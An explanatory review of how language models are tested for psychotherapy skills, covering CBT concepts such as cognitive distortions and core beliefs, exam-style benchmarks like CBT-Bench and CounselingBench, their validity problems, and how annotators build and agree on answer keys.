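# Testing therapeutic skills in language models: cognitive distortions, core beliefs and counselling competence

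## What the tests measure and the therapy ideas behind them

Researchers test whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have the skills psychotherapists use. Many of these tests draw on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy that helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. CBT suits testing because it divides a therapist's reasoning into named steps that testers can turn into questions.

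Suppose a client says, "Maya walked straight past me in the corridor this morning. She ignored me because I'm boring." A CBT therapist would start by separating the event from the client's explanation of it. The situation is that Maya walked past. "She ignored me because I'm boring" is an automatic thought, a quick interpretation that comes to mind in the moment. The client claims to know Maya's reason without having asked her, which CBT therapists call mind reading. Mind reading is a cognitive distortion, a habitual biased pattern of thinking. Beneath the automatic thought there may be a core belief, a deep, general belief about oneself, others or the world. Here it could be "I am unlovable", but a careful therapist would treat that as a guess because the client has said so little.

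Then the therapist has to say something. "Maya was probably just busy" is kind and may well be true, but it only hands the client a replacement thought. A CBT therapist would more likely ask what else might explain why Maya didn't stop. To get at the belief, the therapist could ask: "Suppose she does find you boring. What would that mean about you?" Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CBT-Bench*, put a question of this second sort into an exam for language models, about a client who expects a partner to leave. The examinee has to see that the therapist is probing for a core belief. (CBT-Bench is a benchmark, a standard set of test items, and its three levels run from exam questions through labelling to single replies.)

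### Beck's cognitive model

Aaron Beck developed cognitive behavioural therapy in the 1960s after noticing that his depressed patients often voiced unfounded thoughts, according to StatPearls, an online medical reference. His central idea was that people react to their interpretation of an event as well as to the event itself. StatPearls gives the example of a friend who passes without saying hello. Someone who thinks "he hates me" feels upset and avoids the friend next time, while someone who thinks "he is in a hurry" is not bothered.

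Beck held that beliefs shape automatic thoughts, which is why one person thinks "he hates me" where another thinks "he is in a hurry." Core beliefs are the deepest, and they are global and rigid. Intermediate beliefs lie between core beliefs and automatic thoughts, and they are rules and assumptions such as "To be accepted, I should always please others." *Measuring Cognitive Errors Using the Cognitive Distortions Scale (CDS)* gives the example of a man who greets a friend, gets no answer and thinks that she doesn't care about him. He may hold the core belief that he is unlovable and the intermediate belief that friends stop caring once he lets them down. The therapist hears the automatic thought and has to infer the beliefs behind it.

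The main technique for changing such thoughts is cognitive restructuring, which *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* divides into four steps. Therapist and client identify the automatic thought, work out how it is distorted, challenge it (for instance by listing evidence for and against), then rebut it. The therapist does much of this through Socratic questioning, which means asking questions that let clients examine the thought for themselves.

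Some upsetting thoughts are correct, however. In that case, according to the Beck Institute's *Cognitive Model* (2021), a handout from a CBT training organisation, therapists help to solve the problem, look at the conclusions the patient draws from it, and work on accepting the difficulty. Correct thoughts also make test examples harder to label. If Maya told a colleague last week that the client is dull company, then "she finds me boring" isn't mind reading, but the client's two sentences don't show whether she did. Whoever labels the text has to assume some facts about Maya.

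Over several sessions, a therapist builds a case formulation, a working account of how a client's situations, thoughts, beliefs, feelings and behaviour connect. Judith Beck's *Case Conceptualization Diagram* (2011) shows what goes into one. It has spaces for childhood history, core beliefs, intermediate beliefs and coping strategies, and for three situations, each with its automatic thought, the meaning of that thought, the emotion and the behaviour. The therapist can compare the situations to check whether the same meaning recurs. A typical CBT-Bench labelling item describes only one situation and the thoughts that went with it.

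### Ten distortions and three core beliefs

Beck described a few cognitive distortions in 1963, and David Burns popularised a list of ten in the 1980s (Sage, Keppens and Yannakoudakis, 2025, *A Survey of Cognitive Distortion Detection and Classification in NLP*). Most people think in these ways some of the time, so finding a distortion in a text is not enough to diagnose a disorder. The patterns become more frequent and harder to change in depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder.

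The best-known dataset for detecting cognitive distortions is Therapist Q&A, a public collection of messages that people wrote about their problems, with replies. Sagarika Shreevastava and Peter Foltz labelled 2,530 of these messages with ten distortion types in 2021. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) gives a short description of each type, and Zhang and colleagues kept the same ten for CBT-Bench. Other lists exist, and researchers disagree about how to separate the types. The definitions below follow Zhang and colleagues. What happened in the corridor could prompt any of the ten kinds of thought in a client.

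| Distortion | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing thinking | Sees only two categories where there is a continuum | "Either she says hello or we aren't friends." |
| Mind reading | Believes they know what others think, and passes over likelier possibilities | "She finds me boring." |
| Fortune-telling | Predicts a bad future without considering other outcomes | "Nobody will talk to me at the party on Saturday." |
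| Personalization | Believes others behave badly because of them, and passes over more plausible explanations | "She was scowling because of something I did." |
| Emotional reasoning | Treats a strong feeling as proof, whatever the evidence against it | "I feel rejected, so she has rejected me." |
| Overgeneralization | Draws a sweeping negative conclusion that goes far beyond the situation | "Everyone ends up avoiding me." |
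| Labeling | Puts a fixed, global label on themselves or someone else | "I'm a bore." |
| Should statements | Holds a rigid idea of how people ought to behave, and overrates how bad it is when they don't | "A friend should always stop and talk." |
| Magnification | Blows up the negative or shrinks the positive | "That was a total humiliation." |
| Mental filter | Dwells on one bad detail and loses the whole picture | "We had a lovely lunch on Monday, but all that counts is this morning." |

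The types overlap. "She ignored me because I'm boring" is mind reading, but the client also assumes that they caused Maya's behaviour, which fits personalization. Calling themselves "boring" is also close to labelling. Many datasets therefore treat the task as multi-label classification, in which one text can have several correct labels.

Zhang and colleagues take three main groups of core beliefs from Judith Beck's textbook. People with a helpless core belief see themselves as ineffective at getting things done, protecting themselves or measuring up to others. People with an unlovable core belief think their personal qualities stop them from getting or keeping love and intimacy. A worthless core belief is mainly a moral judgment of oneself as sinful or dangerous to others.

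The group names can mislead a newcomer, who might read "I'm a failure" as worthless, whereas CBT-Bench puts failure under helpless. "I'm boring" points to unlovable if the client fears that nobody will want their company, and to helpless if the client fears falling short of livelier colleagues. All three groups cover beliefs about the self, so a test with only these labels has no place for "The world is a hostile and dangerous place", which StatPearls lists as an example of a core belief.

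### Five kinds of test

*The why, what, when, who and how of assessing CBT competence* (Muse, Kennerley and McManus, 2022) sorts methods of testing human therapists by a hierarchy that the medical educator G. E. Miller published in 1990. Its four levels are knowing the material, knowing how to apply it, showing how in a simulation, and doing it in real practice. Tests for language models follow a similar progression, with five kinds: exam knowledge, recognition of distortions and beliefs, single replies, whole sessions and patient outcomes.

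An exam question is the kind of test furthest from work with a client. For example, the language model might have to choose which of four terms CBT therapists use for the thought about Maya. Its answer shows whether it can recognise "mind reading" among the options, but not whether it would have thought of the term unprompted. Muse and McManus (2013), in *A systematic review of methods for assessing competence in cognitive–behavioural therapy*, raise the same worry about human trainees, who can recognise a correct option that they could not have recalled.

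In a recognition test, the language model reads a description of a situation and the client's thoughts, then names the distortions or core beliefs in it. The tester compares its labels with an answer key, which human annotators have usually prepared beforehand. This is closer to practice because the client's story hasn't been reduced to a textbook example, but the model can't talk to the client. A therapist who can't decide between the core beliefs "unlovable" and "helpless" can ask another question, whereas the model has to guess. The annotators couldn't question the client either.

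In single-reply tests, the language model writes the therapist's next line, and experts or another language model grade it. These tests can detect a failure that labelling tests miss, where a model correctly identifies mind reading but then lectures the client about it. They don't test how the model would respond if the client then said "You're not listening to me".

Whole-session tests require a system to conduct an entire therapy session. According to StatPearls, a CBT session opens with a mood check and a link to the previous session. Therapist and client then agree on an agenda and review the homework before discussing the problems themselves, with feedback and summaries along the way. The session closes with new homework and a final summary. The system must manage all these steps and also judge whether to spend twenty minutes on Maya or two. Its client is often a simulated patient, a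 language model or actor playing a client from a written profile. Muse and McManus warn that role-plays with human trainees can simplify clinical situations. This risk seems at least as great with a simulated patient who gives up a core belief at the first good question.

Most people ultimately care about whether the patients who use a system get better. Muse and colleagues place client outcomes in real practice at the top of the hierarchy, but they caution that outcomes are not a direct measure of competence. Outcomes also depend on how a client responds to treatment and on the quality of the relationship. An outcome study can show that patients improved without identifying what the system did to help them. An exam isolates one piece of knowledge but doesn't show whether that knowledge helps anybody.

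### Which ability has improved?

How well these tests work matters to the public because many people already turn to chatbots for help with their troubles. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Among adults under 30, the share was one in five (Pew Research Center, 2026, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*). *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study of adults who already use generative AI. Nearly a third had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress. These figures are higher partly because only about half of the adults in Pew's survey used chatbots at all, and partly because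 the study Gawel covered counted more kinds of help.

In a Pew survey of June 2026, 39% of Americans said that chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% said they do more to help (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*, 2026). Developers have a more practical interest in the tests, because a system that cannot spot a cognitive distortion such as mind reading needs different work from one that spots it and then lectures the user.

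If a new version of a chatbot scores ten points higher than the old one at naming distortions, it may be following the client's reasoning better. It could also have learned to rely on surface cues, which are words or phrases that predict a label without any understanding of the person's situation, such as "should" for the label "should statements". It may have learned the habits of the annotators who wrote the answer key, or it may have been trained on the test messages, which is a real possibility when they are public. The score alone doesn't distinguish these explanations, and clients benefit mainly if the chatbot follows their reasoning better.

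Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. It also argues that a benchmark score is useful only as an estimate of a capability.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) sets out several ways to check whether a test measures what it is meant to. Face validity is whether the test looks like a fair representation of the ability. Content validity is whether its tasks cover all the important parts of the ability, which is difficult for any single test of therapy skill. Muse and colleagues cite a framework by Anthony Roth and Stephen Pilling with over fifty competences for CBT, of which naming distortions would be a small part. Other checks compare changes in scores on different tasks. If the new chatbot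 really reasons better about distorted thoughts, it should also improve at explaining where the client's conclusion goes beyond the evidence (convergent validity). If it improved just as much on questions about tax law, a general gain in reading or test-taking would be the likelier explanation, and the distortion test would have poor discriminant validity. Criterion validity is whether scores agree with some standard outside the test, such as expert ratings of real sessions.

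*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that many flawed tests of the same ability, analysed together with formal measurement models, can give a better estimate than any one of them. This works best when the tests are flawed in different ways, but tests of CBT skill often share their raw material. Sage and colleagues group seven papers under the Therapist Q&A dataset, including the one that introduced its labels. CBT-Bench is among the seven and takes both its distortion items and its core-belief items from that dataset. If a short message to a stranger reveals too little about what its writer believes, every test built from those messages has the same limitation, and averaging their scores will not correct it.

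## Testing knowledge with exam questions

Zhang and colleagues built CBT-QA, the exam in CBT-Bench, from teaching material rather than Therapist Q&A. Two social work professors supplied 92 multiple-choice questions from their graduate CBT exams. Four CBT experts then wrote 50 questions each, using the professors' questions as a guide, and checked one another's work. Zhang and colleagues discarded the weak questions from the experts' set, which left 178. Of the combined 270 questions, they set aside 50 for uses such as worked examples in a prompt and used the other 220 as the test.

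About 42% of the test covers basic concepts and 34% practical knowledge. In one recall question, the examinee picks the core principle of CBT from four options: acceptance and commitment, mindfulness, the influence of desires, or the links between thoughts, feelings and behaviours. The correct answer is the last, which is basic enough to appear in an encyclopaedia entry on CBT.

Another 18% of the questions describe a short case. In one, a client says, "I don't feel like I'm doing a good job at work." The examinee has to choose the response that starts the downward arrow, a technique in which the therapist keeps asking what a thought would mean if it were true, until they reach a core belief. The therapist could ask how the client's parents used to give feedback, insist that the client is a great worker, ask "What are you worried that might mean?", or ask for evidence for and against the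 thought. The third is right. The fourth is also good CBT, but it tests the thought instead of looking for the belief behind it, so choosing between them takes some understanding. However, the question tells the examinee which technique to use, while in a real session the therapist would have to recognise when to use it.

Zhang and colleagues gave the test to six models in 2024. Scores ranged from 75.9% for Mistral-v0.3-7B, a small open model, to 95.0% for Llama-3.1-405B, with GPT-4o at 94.1%. For a human reference score, two further CBT experts took the same test, marked against the same answer key, and averaged 90.7%. To count as experts, they needed only a graduate degree in a relevant field and at least five hours of CBT training, so a model that scores above 90.7% hasn't necessarily beaten an experienced CBT therapist.

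The scores of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B differ by only two questions, and both models may have lost some points because of flawed questions. In one published item, the examinee has to name the error of making something seem less important. The usual name, minimization, isn't among the options, and two of the options, selective abstraction and mental filtering, are the same distortion by CBT-Bench's own definitions. Other items include the instruction "select all that apply", although the published prompt states that each question has only one right choice. A model that scored 100% would have to match the answer key even on items like these, which would suggest that it had been exposed to the key.

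### Case questions from a licensing exam

*Do Large Language Models Align with Core Mental Health Counseling Competencies?* (Nguyen, Taher and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounselingBench, a larger exam built entirely from cases. Its 1,612 questions on 138 case studies come from three websites that offer mock papers for the National Clinical Mental Health Counseling Examination, a US licensing exam. The similarly named *CounselBench* is a different test, in which mental health professionals grade free-text answers.

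Each question comes with a case file. One file describes a 26-year-old man with schizophrenia who has stopped taking his medication and believes that "the shadow man" is poisoning his food. The counsellor uses the Scale for the Assessment of Positive Symptoms, and the examinee has to choose the symptom it covers from avolition (a lack of goal-directed activity), diminished speech, agitation and social withdrawal. The answer is agitation, because the other three are negative symptoms.

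A student who knows the relevant scale can answer some exam questions without reading the case file. Test builders can find out how common these questions are by rerunning the exam without the case files. If accuracy barely falls, the exam mostly measures recall, even if its case files are long.

Nguyen and colleagues also wanted separate scores for the five areas of competence that the licensing exam covers. Two psychiatrists assigned every question to an area, but they agreed on only 845 of the 1,612, and a licensed counsellor decided the rest. The table gives the number of questions in each area and the accuracy of two of the stronger models.

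| Area | Questions | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling skills and interventions | 599 | 77.4% | 74.1% |
| Intake, assessment and diagnosis | 460 | 80.8% | 73.0% |
| Professional practice and ethics | 274 | 74.9% | 69.9% |
| Treatment planning | 253 | 75.0% | 68.9% |
| Core counselling attributes | 23 | 60.8% | 65.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models struggle with core counselling attributes, such as awareness of how a counsellor's own beliefs affect their work. The 23 questions in this area are limited evidence for that conclusion, and Llama-3-70B answered only one more of them correctly than GPT-4o.

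Overall, GPT-4o answered 78% of the questions correctly. The pass mark was 63%, an average of the pass marks reported for the real exam. Nguyen and colleagues add that models fall short of experts, but they set the expert level at 90% by analogy with medical question sets, not by testing experts.

A model can answer wrongly even when it has the relevant facts. Three experts examined 100 of Llama-3-70B's errors and attributed 46 to missing knowledge, 33 to faulty logic and 21 to mistakes about the context. A model may also answer correctly because the mock exam papers were in its training data. To check, Nguyen and colleagues gave a model the first half of each question, compared its continuation with the original and found no near-copies. This check would catch word-for-word memorisation but could miss answers learned from a paraphrase or a study guide.

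### Do the exams still separate models?

Exam questions distinguish between models at the bottom of the range, but much less at the top. The best scores on CBT-QA were already near the maximum in 2024, and small models have since caught up. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?*, Sinha, Guttal and colleagues (2026) gave the test to four open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. DeepSeek-R1-8B scored 96%, above every model in the 2024 comparison.

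GPT-OSS-20B's score of 89.86% isn't possible on a test of 220 equally weighted questions, because 197 right answers make 89.55% and 198 make 90%. Perhaps the scoring left out answers that the software couldn't read. If so, scores from different models may not cover the same questions.

Models also get high, similar scores on other exams. *PsychCounsel-Bench* (Zeng, 2025) contains 2,252 questions in the style of another US counselling exam, which candidates pass with about 70%. GPT-4o scored 94.4%, Llama-3.3-70B 91.2% and GPT-4o-mini 90.5%.

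At the other end, four small models all scored exactly 26.20%. If the right answer is, say, B in 26.2% of the questions, a model that always answers B has an accuracy of 26.2%. Its precision for B, the share of its B answers that are right, is also 26.2%, and its precision for every other option counts as zero. Averaging these figures, weighted by how often each option is correct, gives 0.262 × 0.262, or 6.86%. Zeng reports this precision for all four models, so either they gave the same answer to every question or the software recorded it that way. A fault in the set-up seems likelier than Zeng's explanation, limited capacity, especially as one of the four was a Mistral-7B model, and a model of that family got three-quarters of CBT-QA right.

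Some exams that testers use suit doctors better than therapists. *PsyEval* (2023), for example, has 727 mental health questions from the US medical licensing exam. Its developers had to pick these out by hand, because words such as "anxiety" also appear in questions about general medicine. Another 153 questions come from two manuals on responding to a mental health crisis.

*TrustMH-Bench* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on a set of medical licensing questions that has the same name as the set in PsyEval. GPT-5.1 scored highest at 87.7%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash (85.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (81.7%). MentalLLaMA, a model specialised for mental health, scored lowest at 24.7%.

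Xiong and colleagues also ranked the twelve models on counselling over several turns, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. All six general-purpose models beat all six specialised ones on both tests, but within the general-purpose group, exam rank did not predict counselling rank. DeepSeek-V3.2 came fifth on the exam and first at counselling, while GPT-5.1 came first on the exam and fourth at counselling. The rank correlation between the two tests, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.80 across all twelve models and −0.03 among the six general-purpose ones. Some of this mismatch may be noise, because six models is a very small sample and the top four counselling scores range only from 0.924 to 0.965.

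### Knowing CBT and using it

*Can LLMs Move Beyond Short Exchanges to Realistic Therapy Conversations?* warns that tests built on isolated questions risk overestimating a model's competence. Sinha and colleagues looked for this gap by comparing exam scores with behaviour in dialogue. They sort a therapist's replies into three strategies, which are easy to see with the client whom Maya walked past:

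- **Validation and reflection** acknowledges the feeling without challenging or endorsing the thought: "That must have stung."
- **Socratic questioning** helps the client examine the thought: "What else might explain why she didn't stop?"
- **Alternative perspective** offers another reading: "Someone watching might have thought she was late for a meeting."

All three have a place in CBT, but a client who gets nothing except validation leaves with the same thought they came in with.

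In a preliminary study, human experts classified the four models' replies and rated their effectiveness from 1 to 5. The models used two kinds of prompt. With the first, the model reads definitions of the strategies and works towards one reply in a single chain of reasoning. With the second, it drafts a reply using each of the three strategies, scores the drafts and sends the best.

| Model | CBT-QA score | Prompt | Effectiveness | Validation | Questioning |
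|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 96.0% | Single chain | 3.53 | 66.7% | 7.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.9% | Single chain | 3.94 | 37.9% | 37.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 80.5% | Three drafts | 4.11 | 54.5% | 36.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | Three drafts | 3.80 | 56.3% | 25.4% |

DeepSeek-R1-8B scored highest on the CBT exam but got the lowest rating for using CBT in its replies, which mostly validated and hardly ever questioned. This result is striking but shaky, because the only statistically significant gap in effectiveness was between DeepSeek and Gemma3, which had different prompts, and Sinha and colleagues don't say how many people did the rating. For a fairer comparison, they also had GPT-5.1 grade replies that all four models wrote without any CBT guidance. It rated 50% of DeepSeek's replies appropriate, against 59% of Gemma3's and 38% of Mistral's. Neither the human raters nor GPT-5.1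 ranked DeepSeek's replies best, and only the human raters ranked them last.

Sinha and colleagues then dropped DeepSeek and ran their main study on the other three models. They took 14 cases from transcripts of role-played CBT sessions that therapists had posted as public videos, excluding cases that involved a risk of self-harm. Each ten-turn dialogue opened with a real line from the client, and GPT-4o-mini played the client from then on. Eight reviewers, including two professors and three psychology students, each read three dialogues, one per model.

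Prompting changed some replies. One client claimed to be the best employee the company had ever had and couldn't see how they could be wrong about their coworkers. Without guidance, Gemma3 replied that even talented people have blind spots. With the three-draft prompt, it asked whether the client could remember any feedback that suggested room for improvement. In the preliminary study, the share of replies that GPT-5.1 judged appropriate was five to seven percentage points higher for each model with the three-draft prompt than without guidance. The single chain did about as well or better for three of the four models, and clearly worse only for Gemma3.

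When given a draft of each kind, GPT-OSS still chose validation in 115 of 140 turns and Mistral in 90. Gemma3 chose questioning in 109 turns, which doesn't fit Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that all the models remained biased towards validation. Mistral chose an alternative perspective only 14 times, Gemma3 once and GPT-OSS never.

Their main evidence that prompting has little effect is a measure of their own, Protocol Leverage Force, which came to between 1.2% and 1.3% for the three models. In simplified form, it is

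F = w × Δ² / (d + ε)

Here Δ is how much closer in meaning the guided reply is to the client's words than the unguided one, d is the guided reply's distance from the model's usual replies, w is the weight of the chosen strategy, and ε is a small allowance for the wording of the prompt. The percentage is easy to misread as the share of replies that changed. Even the clearer shifts in this study were mostly around 0.1, and squaring 0.1 gives 0.01, so the formula tends to produce small numbers whatever the prompt does. The formula doesn't measure the quality of a reply, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. A good Socratic question may well move away from the client's own words.

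The reviewers' ratings don't settle the matter, because the reviewers hardly agreed on which replies to keep. They would have kept the reply that Gemma3 selected in 57.5% of ratings and Mistral's in only 22.2%. But kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was between 0.02 and 0.12, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The study also provides little evidence about the strongest models. The largest model it tested had 20 billion parameters, and it quotes just one reply from a bigger commercial system, GPT-5.3, which offered an interpretation of the client before asking any questions.

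### Using an exam as a screen

Exams take little effort to run, and a low score can be a good reason not to deploy a chatbot. If a chatbot gets many of PsyEval's crisis questions wrong, and the tester has ruled out a formatting fault, nobody should offer it to people in crisis. Scores for each subject area can also show a developer what to fix, provided each area has enough questions.

Zeng calls passing the exam necessary but not sufficient for competent counselling. "Necessary" may be too strong for a chatbot, which could support clients well without knowing the answers to some of the questions. For example, one CounselingBench question is about what a counsellor may ethically do when their treatment facility is about to close, and the right answer is to write a newspaper editorial.

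As with human trainees, a high score shows only that the model can recognise the right answer. The same is true of a gain in score after training on synthetic therapy sessions. *MAGneT* (2025) measures this gain with CounselingBench, which it describes as a test of knowledge. To learn whether a model would think of the downward arrow technique without prompting, a tester has to give it only what the client said, without answer options or the technique's name.

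## Making the answer key for cognitive distortions

The answer key for a cognitive distortion test depends on annotators' judgment, because no textbook gives the correct label for a particular person's message. If two competent readers would label a message differently, a model can lose marks for an answer that a therapist would accept.

Sage and colleagues surveyed 38 studies of distortion detection and meant to compare their results in tables. They gave up because the studies differed in their lists of distortions, their texts, the amount of text that gets a label and the scoring, and too few studies matched on all of these. Seven of the datasets in the survey give an idea of the spread. (CBT-CD is the distortion test in CBT-Bench.)

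| Dataset | Texts | Size | Distortion types | Labels per text | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist Q&A | English messages asking a therapist for advice | 2,530 | 10 | One, sometimes two | Non-experts |
| CBT-CD | English messages from Therapist Q&A | 146 | 10 | Several | Experts |
| PatternReframe | English thoughts from crowd workers | 9,688 | 10 | Several | Crowd workers |
| Thinking Trap | English crowd-sourced thoughts | 600 | 13 | Several | Experts |
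| C2D2 | Mandarin crowd-sourced thoughts | 7,500 | 7 | One | Crowd workers |
| SocialCD-3K | Mandarin social media comments | 3,407 | 12 | Several | Annotators with psychology training |
| KoACD | Korean teenagers' questions, rewritten by language models | 108,717 | 10 | One | Language models |

### Which list of distortions

Burns's list of ten is the usual starting point, and Sage and colleagues recommend it as the default, but two datasets can each take ten types from Burns and end up with different lists. In *Detecting Cognitive Distortions from Patient-Therapist Interactions*, Shreevastava and Foltz (2021) split his "jumping to conclusions" into mind reading and fortune-telling for the Therapist Q&A dataset, and left out "disqualifying the positive". Kim and Kim (2025), in *KoACD*, kept both of Burns's categories. "She finds me boring" is therefore mind reading in Therapist Q&A and jumping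 to conclusions in KoACD. "She only had lunch with me to be polite" fits "disqualifying the positive" in KoACD, but a Therapist Q&A annotator would have to label it mental filter or magnification.

One reason to use a finer list is that a tester who labels mind reading and fortune-telling separately can merge them later, whereas splitting a combined label requires relabelling. But each extra type adds boundaries for annotators to disagree about. *Validating the architecture of cognitive distortions in Russian discourse using artificial intelligence* (Gajniyarov, 2026) has the longest list here, with 18 types, including rumination and learned helplessness. The Cognitive Distortion Scale, a questionnaire from 2000, has five.

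Short definitions don't settle where one distortion ends and another begins. Kim and Kim illustrate all-or-nothing thinking with "If I fail this test, I'm a total failure" and labelling with "I made a mistake, so I'm a total failure." Those examples won't help an annotator much with a new message that ends in "I'm a total failure." A rule is more useful if it specifies what does *not* count. Gajniyarov's instructions for personalization, for example, exclude "I felt sad when X happened" and include "X happened because I am unworthy". The experts who labelled a newer set of conversations for *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) kept adding guidelines as they worked, including one for distinguishing catastrophizing from overgeneralization.

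### Where the texts come from

Messages from real clients are the hardest to get. *Automated Detection of Cognitive Distortions in Text Exchanges* (Tauscher, Lybarger and colleagues, 2022) used 7,354 of them, from 39 people with serious mental illness who texted with clinicians for 12 weeks as part of a trial. Nobody had prompted these clients to produce distorted thoughts, and only about a quarter of the messages contained one of the five types the annotators looked for.

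Other collections contain far more distortion. In Therapist Q&A, annotators found it in about 61% of messages. In Gajniyarov's corpus, mostly comments on YouTube psychology channels, language models labelled 96% of the texts as distorted. In SocialCD-3K, every post is labelled with at least one distortion. Qi, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Supervised Learning and Large Language Model Benchmarks on Mental Health Datasets* how they searched a Chinese blog's comments for words such as "depression" and "despair" and removed the encouraging comments. A test built only on the remaining posts can't detect a model that labels everything as distorted, because "none" is never the right answer.

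Another option is to have people write the examples. Clinical psychologists wrote 1,509 pairs in Spanish for *Automated detection and classification of cognitive distortions* (Zakreva-Prykolota, De Prisco and colleagues, 2026), each containing a distorted thought and a healthier alternative. The pairs help check whether a model can tell the two apart when the topic stays the same. But people who write examples to order tend to make the distortion obvious, which Sage and colleagues see as the main weakness of crowd-sourced datasets. Shreevastava and Foltz mention an earlier classifier whose score fell from 0.68 on crowd-sourced examples to 0.45 on counselling texts.

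Language models added much of the distorted thinking in KoACD. Kim and Kim began with 37,124 questions that teenagers had posted on a Korean advice site. Two models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, took turns proposing a distortion for each question and accepting or rejecting the other's proposal. They agreed on a distortion for 19,782 questions. They rejected every proposal for the other 17,342, which might have made a good set of undistorted texts. Instead, Kim and Kim had models rewrite these questions to display whichever distortions were scarce, and the rewrites make up 48% of the finished dataset. For "discounting the positive", 822 texts started from a question where the models had found that distortion, and 9,873 started from a question where they had found none.

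Two psychology experts later rated how well the labels fitted samples of the texts, on a scale from 1 to 3. Texts rewritten to contain a distortion averaged 2.74, and those where the models had found one averaged 2.32. This difference is to be expected, because writing a clear example of personalization is easier than spotting it in a teenager's own account. But the texts with the higher average are also the less natural ones.

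Therapist Q&A at least seems to contain people's own words, though neither Sage and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues could trace the platform it came from.

### How much text, and how many labels

Most datasets attach labels to a sentence or a single utterance. This makes labelling simpler, but "she ignored me" may be a distortion or a plain fact, and the context needed to tell which is often in another sentence. Sharma and colleagues looked at a sample of C2D2 and judged its fragments too short to identify distortions reliably. Gajniyarov instead used whole comments of at least 200 characters, reasoning that a distortion can take several sentences to unfold.

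In a conversation, the missing context may be in an earlier message. Lybarger, Tauscher and colleagues, in *Identifying Distorted Thinking in Patient-Therapist Text Message Exchanges*, therefore gave their model the conversation history along with the message it had to label. Sage and colleagues report that this raised the model's score for detecting distortion from 0.68 to 0.73. The annotators need the same history, or a model will lose marks for using information that the annotators never had.

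Longer texts pose a different problem because they often contain several distortions. Shreevastava and Foltz asked their annotators to pick the dominant one, judged by severity, and to add a second only if they found the choice too hard. Two annotators could both see mind reading and personalization in "She ignored me because I'm boring" but count as disagreeing because they chose different ones as dominant.

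Two annotators labelled about 730 messages in Therapist Q&A and chose the same dominant label for 33.7% of them. Agreement rose only to about 40% when Shreevastava and Foltz also took the second labels into account, so second labels don't explain most of the disagreement. They also asked annotators to flag the sentences that had led them to see a distortion. Those flags could show whether two people read the same sentence differently or were looking at different sentences, which would help in revising the guidelines.

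Letting annotators assign as many labels as they like fits clinical reality better but costs more. According to Qi and colleagues, C2D2 was limited to single labels to save money.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Raw agreement is easy to misread, because annotators who guess will sometimes agree. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed share of texts on which the annotators agree. P_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did.

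Suppose two annotators read 100 messages and decide whether each contains a should statement. Each says yes to 10 messages, and they overlap on 5 of these. They agree on 90 messages in total, so raw agreement is 90%. By chance, both would say yes to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of messages and no to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Raw agreement is much higher than kappa mainly because should statements are rare and both annotators say no most of the time.

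This version, Cohen's kappa, is for two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends it to three or more, and Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that can also handle missing labels.

Shreevastava and Foltz published only raw agreement, but their figures allow a rough estimate of kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Their annotators agreed 61% of the time on whether a message was distorted. Across the dataset, 39.2% of messages were labelled "no distortion". If both annotators used that label at that rate, chance agreement would be 0.392² + 0.608² = 0.52, and kappa would be about 0.18. On the specific type of distortion, they agreed 33.7% of the time, which also gives a kappa of about 0.18 if the ten distortions were equally common and "no distortion" counted as an eleventh label. Despite the gap in raw agreement, the annotators had about as much trouble deciding whether a thought was distorted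 as deciding which distortion it showed.

Shreevastava and Foltz blame the low agreement partly on the psychology literature, which doesn't separate the types clearly. Other teams have done much better with similar types. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78 for SocialCD-3K, and kappa was 0.67 for C2D2 and 0.73 for distortion type in the conversations from *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions*. In that last project, three experts revised their manual until kappa reached 0.70 before labelling in bulk. Such practice clearly helps people apply a manual consistently, but a high kappa doesn't show that therapists who had never seen the manual would agree with the labels. PatternReframe, which relied on crowd workers, had an alpha of only 0.36.

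Published agreement figures also differ in what they compare. The kappa of 0.78 that Sage and colleagues list for KoACD measures agreement between two experts who rated 900 rewritten texts for consistency, accuracy and fluency, but didn't label any from scratch. Gajniyarov's kappa of 0.73 compares the language models' labels with those of one psychologist on 1,000 texts. It covers all 18 distortion types together, without a breakdown, so agreement on some of the rarer types could be poor without anyone noticing.

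### When a model agrees with annotators as well as they agree with each other

Tauscher and colleagues used better-qualified annotators than most. One was a licensed counsellor with a doctorate, and the other had a master's degree in psychology. The two practised on messages from three clients, discussed their differences and refined the definitions. Then both labelled the same 2,318 messages from nine clients, reaching a kappa of 0.51. They divided the remaining clients between them, so roughly two-thirds of the messages in the answer key were each labelled by only one annotator.

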